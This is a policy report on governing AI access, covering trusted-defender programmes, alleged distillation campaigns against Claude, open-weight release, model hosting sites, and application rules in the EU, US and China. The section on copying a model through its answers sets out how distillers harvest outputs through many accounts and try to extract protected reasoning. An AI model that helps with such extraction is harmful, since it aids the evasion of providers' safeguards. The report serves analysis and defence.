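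OpenAI offers two levels of access to GPT-6 Astra under the same name. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. At launch in September, OpenAI reserved the full cyber functions for a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak, its programme for defenders.

In both cases the developer chooses the users. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes Daybreak as being for "trusted defenders" doing authorised security work. That description doesn't specify what evidence applicants must provide or whether they can appeal a refusal. OpenAI's examples are mostly public bodies, including NATO's communications agency, the EU cyber agency ENISA, the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry. OpenAI would find it harder to assess a small security firm it doesn't know, or a volunteer who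 maintains important open-source software.

The approved users have found real flaws. Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in MikroTik router software, which the manufacturer fixed. In a European review of 27 software projects that used models from several developers, maintainers checked 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% as genuine. OpenAI reported these results in its own announcement, which includes no comparison with what the same experts would have found using public models.

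The US government is increasingly involved in these decisions. Since its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, the White House has set up a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies access to the most advanced models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes widespread uncertainty outside the administration about how the programme works.

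The National Security Agency (NSA) has a key role in a separate, voluntary programme for testing models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the government's process with AI companies were confidential. Some secrecy is reasonable when officials test a model's hacking skills, but it is much harder to justify for the criteria by which a company becomes a trusted partner, because early access is commercially valuable and outsiders can't tell whether officials grant it for security reasons or as a favour.

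Anthropic offers one piece of evidence that stronger safeguards on a public model can work. It says the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because the safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they considered less well protected. The safeguards protected Fable but did not end the attempts at copying, and a determined customer will look for the provider with the weakest safeguards.

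### Copying a model through its answers

Zhipu was attempting distillation, which lets a developer copy much of what a model can do without ever obtaining its weights. Through an API it works like this:

1. The developer collects thousands or millions of tasks, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, often through many accounts so that no single one attracts attention.
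3. It saves the answers and, if it can get them, the reasoning that led to them.
4. It discards the bad examples and fine-tunes its own model on the rest.

A stronger model's reasoning is especially valuable for training a new model because it shows how to solve a problem, which an answer alone doesn't. The stronger model can also grade the new model's work, which helps with reinforcement learning.

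Distillation is legitimate if the owner of the stronger model allows it, and developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of outputs to build competing models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September report gave much larger figures for later campaigns. The daily averages below are calculated from that report's totals.

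| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

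By a rough calculation, this training needs little computing power. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion tokens. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 on them would take about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 2% of its original training compute. A cluster at the November 2026 rental limit could do that in less than three days. The developer doing the training still needs a good base model. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats the practice as a national-security threat, partly because it helps Chinese developers make up for their shortage of chips.

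Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept the exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If this is true, people who thought they were using a Chinese model were sending their data to an American company.

### How strong is the evidence?

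The accusations no longer come only from Anthropic. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI had found related activity across more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot.

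China's Ministry of Commerce called the American agencies' claims groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry said distillation is a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times when the newspaper reported an earlier accusation in June, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). A former head of a SenseTime research institute told the newspaper that the allegations were an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

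Distillation is common, as the ministry says, but that does not answer the more specific allegation of fake accounts and stolen payment cards. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, request data and information from industry partners. It has not published logs that would let outsiders check this, and it would benefit commercially if governments restricted its Chinese rivals. The US advisory is not fully independent support either, because OpenAI and Anthropic strongly championed the investigation behind it, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026).

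Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents and found that Chinese industry increasingly trains models on the outputs of American ones, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*. In one 2024 study, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The documents make the general practice hard to dispute, but they do not prove the covert campaigns. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that they were willing to act on proven theft, so publishing stronger evidence could help.

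### Can a provider stop distillation?

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning, and Anthropic has made it harder to move protected reasoning between accounts. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract the protected reasoning. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%. The company has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of a campaign starting, and says it has refused trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

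The reduction is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company can only measure harvesting that it detects. It also says it doesn't know how long the safeguards will hold. Even a 99% cut would leave a campaign of Alibaba's size with about 1.5 million exchanges, 300 times as many answers as the Shanghai researchers used. The safeguards therefore seem more likely to slow distillation and raise its cost than to end it.

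Anthropic's tighter defences may also have pushed distillers to other providers. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports anonymous claims that the two companies turned to OpenAI after Anthropic tightened its defences. Nobody has published technical evidence for this, but it would be consistent with Zhipu's alleged behaviour. Providers could respond by sharing information about suspicious accounts, which Anthropic says it already does with other AI companies.

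### Who watches the provider?

Structured access gives private companies a lot of power over who can use an important technology. A provider could refuse a customer for safety reasons or because the customer had become a competitor. Shevlane suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules and companies could apply them, as shops apply age limits on alcohol. He also points out that publishing a model gives people the freedom to use it but no say over how others do, though an API customer usually has neither that freedom nor a say. Government involvement is an improvement only if the rules are public and customers can challenge decisions, and the American programmes do not yet seem to work that way.

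Outside researchers cannot examine the weights of a closed model, and defences against distillation make other research harder too. For example, a researcher checking whether Claude's reasoning matches its answers now sees only a summary of that reasoning. According to Anthropic, one Chinese developer tried more than 12,000 ways to extract Claude's reasoning. A safety researcher testing the same safeguards could produce very similar traffic and lose their account.

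Shevlane suggests that researchers could send an analysis tool to the developer, which would run it on the model and return the results. Alternatively, the developer could give approved researchers deeper access if they agreed not to share details that would help someone copy the model. Both arrangements let the developer decide who may investigate it, and it could turn away its most persistent critics, so he also proposes that governments require a minimum level of access.

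Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. Anthropic's investigators found surveillance footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, an engineer's passwords and other sensitive material in the requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek had allegedly forwarded. The findings helped expose the forwarding, but they also show how much a provider can learn about people who never chose to use its service. Shevlane thinks monitoring can respect privacy but leaves the method to future work. A provider could at least delete ordinary conversations quickly and let staff read only those that its software had flagged, though early deletion would make slow, careful abuse harder to find.

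All these controls are weaker when the provider doesn't know who the user is. The companies named in the American advisory sent requests through cloud providers, through services that resell many companies' models, and through unofficial resellers known as "transfer stations", according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic says SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors. If so, Anthropic had no SenseTime account to ban for those conversations.

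A provider could require authorised resellers to check their customers' identities and attach a stable code to each customer's requests. The provider could then notice a pattern in one customer's requests, or block that customer, without learning the customer's name. Unofficial resellers would ignore the requirement, so the provider would still have to find their accounts from payment details and traffic.

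## What can be governed once a model's weights are public?

A developer that sells access to a model through an API can close an abuser's account. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, run the model on their own machines without an account, and pass the weights on. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the powers the developer permanently gives up: monitoring use, banning users, improving the safeguards on copies already in circulation, and withdrawing the model. Users can also alter the model, including its safeguards.

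Some control is possible before a model's weights are released, and some remains afterwards through the sites that host the weights, the cloud services that run the model and the products that companies build on it.

### Degrees of release

The term "open model" has no single accepted definition, as Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) points out. The table uses the categories in Epoch AI's model database and adds one for fully open models.

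| Degree of release | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | Nothing | Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician |
| Hosted product without an API | Use the developer's own product | Inflection-1 |
| API | Build products that send requests to the model | GPT-5.5 |
| Open weights, non-commercial | Run and alter the model, but not for business | Baichuan-7B |
| Open weights, restricted use | Use it in business within the licence's limits | Gemma 4 31B |
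| Open weights, unrestricted | Use it for almost anything | Kimi K2.6 |
| Fully open | Also study or repeat the training, using the published data and code | OLMo |

The step from an API to weights under a non-commercial licence matters most for misuse, since a fraudster will ignore the licence. Scientists care more about the step from open weights to a fully open model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that researchers cannot fully reproduce a model's training without its data and code, and Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) argues that science needs models that are truly open source.

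### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag between closed and open-weight models is roughly how long a new capability stays behind an API provider's controls. Estimates of the lag depend on what researchers measure.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Combined score on many benchmarks | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | The same | 4 months |
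| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Combined score on cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI estimated the four-month lag by taking the best open-weight model available on each day and finding the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It counted a model as not significantly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of comparisons when the benchmark scores were repeatedly resampled. The lag was six months if the open model's own score had to be higher than the other model's.

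Epoch AI says its method may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more for the public ones, and the leading closed developers do not always release their best models.

AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. Its internal tests had found a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

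A month later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the best closed models. It reached step 17 of the same attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI is AISI's American counterpart.) But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

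The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which a member of the public cannot do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For an ordinary criminal, a well-guarded American model's practical advantage over a Chinese open-weight one may therefore be much smaller than these results suggest, and the Chinese model may even be more useful.

### The decision to publish

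Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American testers published their findings on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. Moonshot went ahead and released them under its own licence, TechInformed reported. Releasing a hosted version before the weights is still useful because it gives outsiders time to test the model and warn defenders, but someone needs the authority to act on a bad result.

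The US government has little such authority. Its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A compulsory licence for publishing weights could also face a First Amendment challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme.

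The US government could not license a Chinese developer's releases, and most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. The Chinese government therefore has more influence than the US or the EU over which models' weights become public. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. "World-leading" language models could also face limits on use abroad.

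Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Chinese developers have since become more cautious. Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, although it may also have had a commercial motive, since customers who can't download a model have to pay to use it. Zhipu had already reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the model's weights in August.

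*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release based on a model's demonstrated safety and the setting in which people will use it. This would be better than treating all open models alike, but the safety tests would have to cover the modified versions users could make as well as the version the developer publishes.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold things it knows. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This is one of the few safeguards included in every copy of the model, and users can't restore the missing knowledge just by getting the model to stop refusing.

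Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material about hacking from training balanced cost and effectiveness well, "but it's not perfect". According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), technical safeguards on open models will probably withstand only a limited amount of tampering.

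Filtering can also take useful knowledge away from defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. The recent Chinese models are supposed to be worse at attack and better at defence, but both skills draw on the same understanding of how software fails. Filtering is probably more practical for a narrow subject, such as how to make a particular virus more dangerous.

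### Licences and hosting sites

A licence can ban particular uses or require large companies to negotiate separate terms. It works best on companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. The developer can sue a company that breaks the terms, but it first has to discover the breach without any usage logs to search.

Hosting sites can remove a model whatever its licence allows. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) studied incidents on three of them: Hugging Face, the largest model hub; GitHub, which mainly hosts code; and Civitai, which specialises in image models. The main practices they found were licensing, access restrictions, automated moderation and developing policies in public. All four have limits, because a model can both contain illegal material and be used to make it, so judging a model, unlike judging a photograph, involves guessing what people will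 do with it.

The easiest cases are models with an obvious harmful purpose. In 2019 GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, software that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a chatbot trained on posts from a notoriously racist message board. Both sites acted after the software had spread.

### What payment companies made Civitai change

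404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* describes Civitai as a critical resource for people making non-consensual pornography. 404 Media reported that in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the site banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped users from earning money on likenesses of real people and made such content harder to find. Its card processor still dropped it, and from 23 May users could no longer buy the site's currency or start a membership by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

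Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced on 22 May that the site would remove all models and images of real people, even innocuous ones. Civitai called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It told users that it was also keeping its earlier bans because lifting them would end any chance of accepting cards again. New American and European laws were another reason for the change, but the payment companies set the deadline.

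Uploaders had a short time to retrieve their models before Civitai removed them. 404 Media found that users organised an archive on the chat service Discord and uploaded about 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. Many others moved to a rival site, Tensor.Art, which soon announced similar restrictions under similar pressure.

The ban probably reduced casual abuse, since Civitai had made these models easy to find and use. But it did not destroy the models, and a host that doesn't depend on card payments could ignore the same pressure. Leaving this decision to payment companies is also uncomfortable, because they answer to no voter or court for where they draw the line, and their restrictions covered harmless pictures too. Civitai later split into two sites, partly to satisfy processors, and described plans for thousands of independent communities that no processor or government could shut down,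 which would leave no central host to pressure.

### The clouds that run open models

The largest open-weight models are too big for most people's computers. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so holding them takes at least nine H100s. Most users therefore rent machines or pay a company such as Together or Fireworks to run the model. These hosting companies see all the requests sent to them and can screen them and close accounts, just as OpenAI or Anthropic can. A regulator could set standards for these hosts, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose.

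A customer who rents bare machines is much harder to supervise. Renting nine H100s costs $18 to $27 an hour at the prices used earlier, and such a small order would not look suspicious. Smaller models don't need the cloud. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year (*Open-weight models*). Rules for cloud companies therefore add perhaps another year of partial control over a given capability.

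Once a model's weights are public, oversight has to rely mostly on the application. An app store can reject a product and a regulator can fine the company that sells it, whichever model the product uses, but neither can do much about a criminal using a private copy of the model.

### Where the EU's open-source exemption ends

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source providers from only two duties: keeping technical documentation and giving information to companies that build on the model (Orrick, *The EU AI Act*, 2024).

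To qualify, a provider must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider also may not monetise the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A model with a non-commercial licence would not qualify, even if anyone can download it.

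The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so Llama 3.1 405B would not qualify, but newer and better models can. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the threshold for systemic risk, and gives it a capability score of 148. The original GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the threshold, and scores 126. Unless the Commission designates Kimi K2.5 individually, some duties that would apply to GPT-4 do not apply to Kimi K2.5, even though it is more capable.

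Even full coverage would have limited effect after publication, because a recall order might get the file taken off Hugging Face but would not remove copies from private machines. For open-weight models, the most useful EU duties are therefore those a provider must meet before release, such as testing and risk assessment.

### How much risk does an open model add?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the right measure is marginal risk. This is the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as a search engine. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method. A recent finding by Epoch AI about the browser Firefox shows how they work:

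1. **Specify the threat.** A criminal attacks people whose browsers have not yet received a security update.
2. **Assess the existing risk.** Skilled attackers can already study a published fix to work out what flaw it repairs.
3. **Assess existing defences.** Browsers update automatically, so the criminal has limited time.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** GLM-5.3 turned fixes that were public but had not reached users into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.
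5. **Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against.** Firefox's developers could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.
6. **State the uncertainties.** The finding does not show how many criminals would do this, or how easily they could do it with a closed model.

Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk, and that in some cases the risk was low. This was a reasonable correction to studies that showed a model giving dangerous advice but did not establish whether the same advice was already available through a web search.

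Critics reply that marginal risk grows with capability. They argue that a model that can carry out most of an attack by itself adds much more risk than a 2024 model that provided little more information than a search engine. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November 2026 that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm". The security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. That shows misuse, but not that the hackers would have failed without an open model.

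The choice of baseline can also hide a growing risk. If each developer compares its model only with the last one published, every release appears to add little risk, even when ten releases together add a lot. Better safeguards on closed models also raise the marginal risk of open ones, because criminals can no longer use the closed models instead.

### What restrictions would cost

Open weights let researchers check a developer's claims without its permission. AISI uses them in its own safety research, although its study warns about their risks. A hospital can also run an open-weight model on its own machines, so patient records stay there and no supplier can change or withdraw the model. Users of Chinese models have the same protection. Just Security criticises those models' weak safeguards but notes that Americans can inspect the models and run them entirely on American hardware.

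Brookings (2026) is mainly concerned with competition, and warns that rules penalising open models would favour closed developers in the United States and let other countries lead in open ones. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, compares open models to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Cloud companies have a commercial interest in open models, since people who download a large one need somewhere to run it, but that does not make the comparison wrong. The comparison is weakest on repair, because maintainers can fix a flaw in open-source software and users want the update, while a criminal who benefits from a model's flaw has no reason to switch to a fixed version.

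Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't change its defences that quickly. Papadatos's argument is stronger for hospitals, which are slow to update their systems, while Delangue's is stronger for browsers and cloud services, whose makers can protect almost all their users with one update.

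Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access without offering an alternative may move risks elsewhere instead of reducing them. Countries in the Global South have few large data centres, and open weights are one of their most realistic routes to AI that no foreign company controls. If they lost legal access, their developers might turn to unsupervised copies. The 5,000 models that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face are a small example of risks moving elsewhere. However, those files were already public, and a model that its developer never publishes is much harder to move.

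Gomes proposes running open models on chips that can prove what software they are executing, combined with other safeguards. A government could then give people wide access to a capable model while checking how they ran it. But the necessary hardware is years from wide use, and the scheme would not affect weights that people can already run on ordinary chips. For now, Hedlin's proposal that the United States fund safer open-weight models, good enough for people to choose them, may be a more practical way to keep users away from poorly guarded ones.

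## What has to be governed at the application?

A jobseeker can use a language model to write a cover letter, and an employer can use the same model to reject the application. The weights, chips and API are the same in both cases. Whether the rejection was unfair depends on the job, the other candidates and how much the employer relied on the model. A rule against unfair hiring therefore has to apply to the employer or to the company that sold it the hiring software.

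### Who knows what about a rejected applicant?

Suppose a retailer has 400 applicants for warehouse jobs. Its recruitment software sends each CV and the job description to a model through an API and gets back a score out of 100. The retailer interviews the 96 people with the highest scores.

| Company | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Which server maker or cloud company bought its chips | That anyone uses them for hiring |
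| Cloud operator | Who rents the machines and how hard they work | What the CVs contain |
| Model developer | The text of each CV and its score | Whom the retailer interviewed, and why |
| Software seller | The scoring instructions, and the scores for all its customers | Whether managers followed the scores, unless they report back |
| Employer | Whom it interviewed and rejected, and what the job requires | How the model produced a score |

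Suppose half of the applicants were women, and the retailer interviewed 60 men and 36 women. That is 30% of the men and 18% of the women, so a woman's chance of an interview was 60% of a man's. Under guidelines that US agencies issued in 1978, a ratio below 80% is a rough sign that a selection method may be disadvantaging a group.

The model developer could not find this pattern in any single request, because the model scores each CV separately. The ratio doesn't prove discrimination, since more of the men may have had a forklift licence that the job requires, which the employer can check. But an employer that hires three people a year will have too few applicants to notice a pattern, while the software seller could find one by combining results from hundreds of customers. This is a good reason to give duties to both the employer and the seller.

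### How the EU regulates uses

The EU's AI Act prohibits some uses of AI, imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk, and leaves most of the rest alone. The first eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) summarises them. For example, police may not use someone's face or personality alone to predict that they will commit a crime, and companies may not build facial-recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet. The retailer may not use webcams to detect its workers' emotions. The maximum fine for breaking a prohibition is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

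The Act classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, so companies may sell it if they meet certain duties. The seller, called the provider, must assess the risks, check the quality of its data, document and test the system, and design it so that it keeps logs and a person can overrule it. The retailer that uses the system, called the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the system.

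The retailer could take on the provider's duties by accident. Under the Act, a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can become the provider of a high-risk system. A shop manager who pastes CVs into a chatbot and asks it to rank them is unlikely to know this, and the chatbot's developer may not know that the manager works for a retailer.

The Act exempts software that performs only a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned CVs into text, as long as it doesn't profile people. This partly addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that a "high-risk" label can cover a whole field.

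These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Rules for areas such as employment, education, biometrics and border control now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys, from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*. The delay is meant to give standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that companies will follow. Until then, a rejected applicant must rely mainly on older laws against discrimination and on data-protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions.

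The Act's transparency rules did start in August 2026. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally disclose that it is artificial.

### What a medical regulator can do

Medical regulators already judge software by its use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks mainly at what a maker intends its product to do. A company needs the FDA's permission to sell a model for finding tumours in scans, but a clinic doesn't need permission to use the same model to write appointment letters. The company has to submit evidence about that task, often by comparing its product with a device already on the market.

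Updates are awkward for this system because a developer may change a model every few months. The FDA lets a device maker submit a plan listing the changes it expects to make and the tests each version must pass. The maker can then release updates that follow the plan without applying again. A company that builds its device on another company's API can do this only if the model's developer keeps the old version available until the company has finished testing the new one.

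The intended-use test also leaves gaps. The FDA doesn't normally treat a general chatbot as a medical device if its developer doesn't market it for diagnosis, even though many people ask chatbots about their symptoms. US law also excludes some software that advises doctors, if the doctors can review the basis for its advice.

California also puts a duty on the clinic. Its new law AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. The software may still advise. The law works well alongside FDA testing, because the FDA can test a product before patients encounter it but cannot see whether a busy doctor accepts every answer.

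Employment has no equivalent of the FDA. Regulators can compare a tumour detector's answers with biopsy results, but they have no such test for whether a rejected applicant would have been a good worker. Employment law therefore relies much more on procedure and on complaints from the people affected.

### California's limits on firing by algorithm

California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", is an example of a procedural rule. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. If an employer relies primarily on the system, a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews.

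Suppose software reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. If a reviewer checks her file and finds that she was on protected leave, the employer cannot use the flag to fire her, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*. If the reviewer confirms the absences, the employer must tell her in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system, and she can ask for a description of the data about her that it used.

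The law covers a wide range of tools, including productivity scores and customer ratings, but it doesn't define "primarily relies". An employer could claim that the software was only one factor and so avoid both the review and the notice. A reviewer could also look quickly at the same data and approve whatever the software recommends. The notice is probably the stronger protection, because an employee can't challenge an automated decision that she doesn't know about.

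SB 947 would not help the retailer's rejected applicants. An earlier version, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, and protected contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. From January 2027, a separate law, AB 1883, will prohibit employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer people's emotions, almost two years after the EU's similar ban, with an exception for safety.

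### China's rules on companions

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, address a harm that builds up over many conversations. Providers must warn users about excessive use and step in when they detect addictive behaviour, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. They may not generate content that triggers extreme emotions in minors or encourages dependence that crowds out real relationships, and they may not train models on sensitive conversations.

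The largest companies responded by removing features. ByteDance announced that custom personas on Doubao, which has more than 300 million monthly users, would go offline on 15 July. Alibaba said Qwen's human-like characters would go offline on 10 July, and Tencent had already withdrawn Yuanbao's in June. Popular personas had included virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, unlicensed therapists and copies of pop idols, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*.

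Doubao told users only that it was making a "product adjustment". *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry observer who said the companies may also have wanted to stop spending money on features that earned little. But three big companies withdrew similar features within weeks of the same deadline, so the rules were probably the main reason.

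AI companionship continued in China after the withdrawals. ByteDance directed Doubao users to a separate companion app, where it can add age checks and usage warnings without imposing them on people who use Doubao for other tasks. Users can also still ask an ordinary chatbot to play a girlfriend, unless the provider trains the model to refuse or adds a filter. The rules changed products quickly because a few companies run the most popular ones. Some users objected that they were losing long-term companions. ByteDance gave Doubao users until 15 October to export their conversations before it deleted them.

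### App stores and sexual images of real people

Apple and Google control the main app stores for phones. They review apps before listing them, process payments, take up to 30% of in-app purchases, and can remove apps. This gives them a lot of power over "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude.

Public attention turned to the problem in January 2026, when users of X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women so that they appeared in bikinis or underwear. Some of the pictures were of minors. X first limited the feature to paying subscribers and later said it would stop Grok from making such edits. Three US senators and a coalition of advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both apps remained available, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*.

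The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, then used AI-generated pictures of clothed women to test other apps. It found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's App Store that could undress the women or put them in minimal clothing. There were 64 different apps, 38 of them in both stores. They had earned $117 million, so the stores' share could have been as much as $35 million.

Later investigations kept finding more. The table also uses figures from Business Today's *Banned but booming* (2026), TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*, and International Business Times' *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools*.

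| Investigation in 2026 | Apps found | Downloads | Removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Transparency Project, January | 55 on Google Play, 47 on the App Store | 705 million | Google 31, Apple 27 or 28 |
| Tech Transparency Project, April | 20 on Google Play, 18 on the App Store | 483 million | Google 7, Apple 15 |
| San Francisco's city attorney, July | 5 on Google Play, 8 on the App Store | Not reported | Google 5, Apple 3 |
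| AI Forensics, September | 27 live on Google Play | 350,000 | Google most of them; Apple 19 from the same network |

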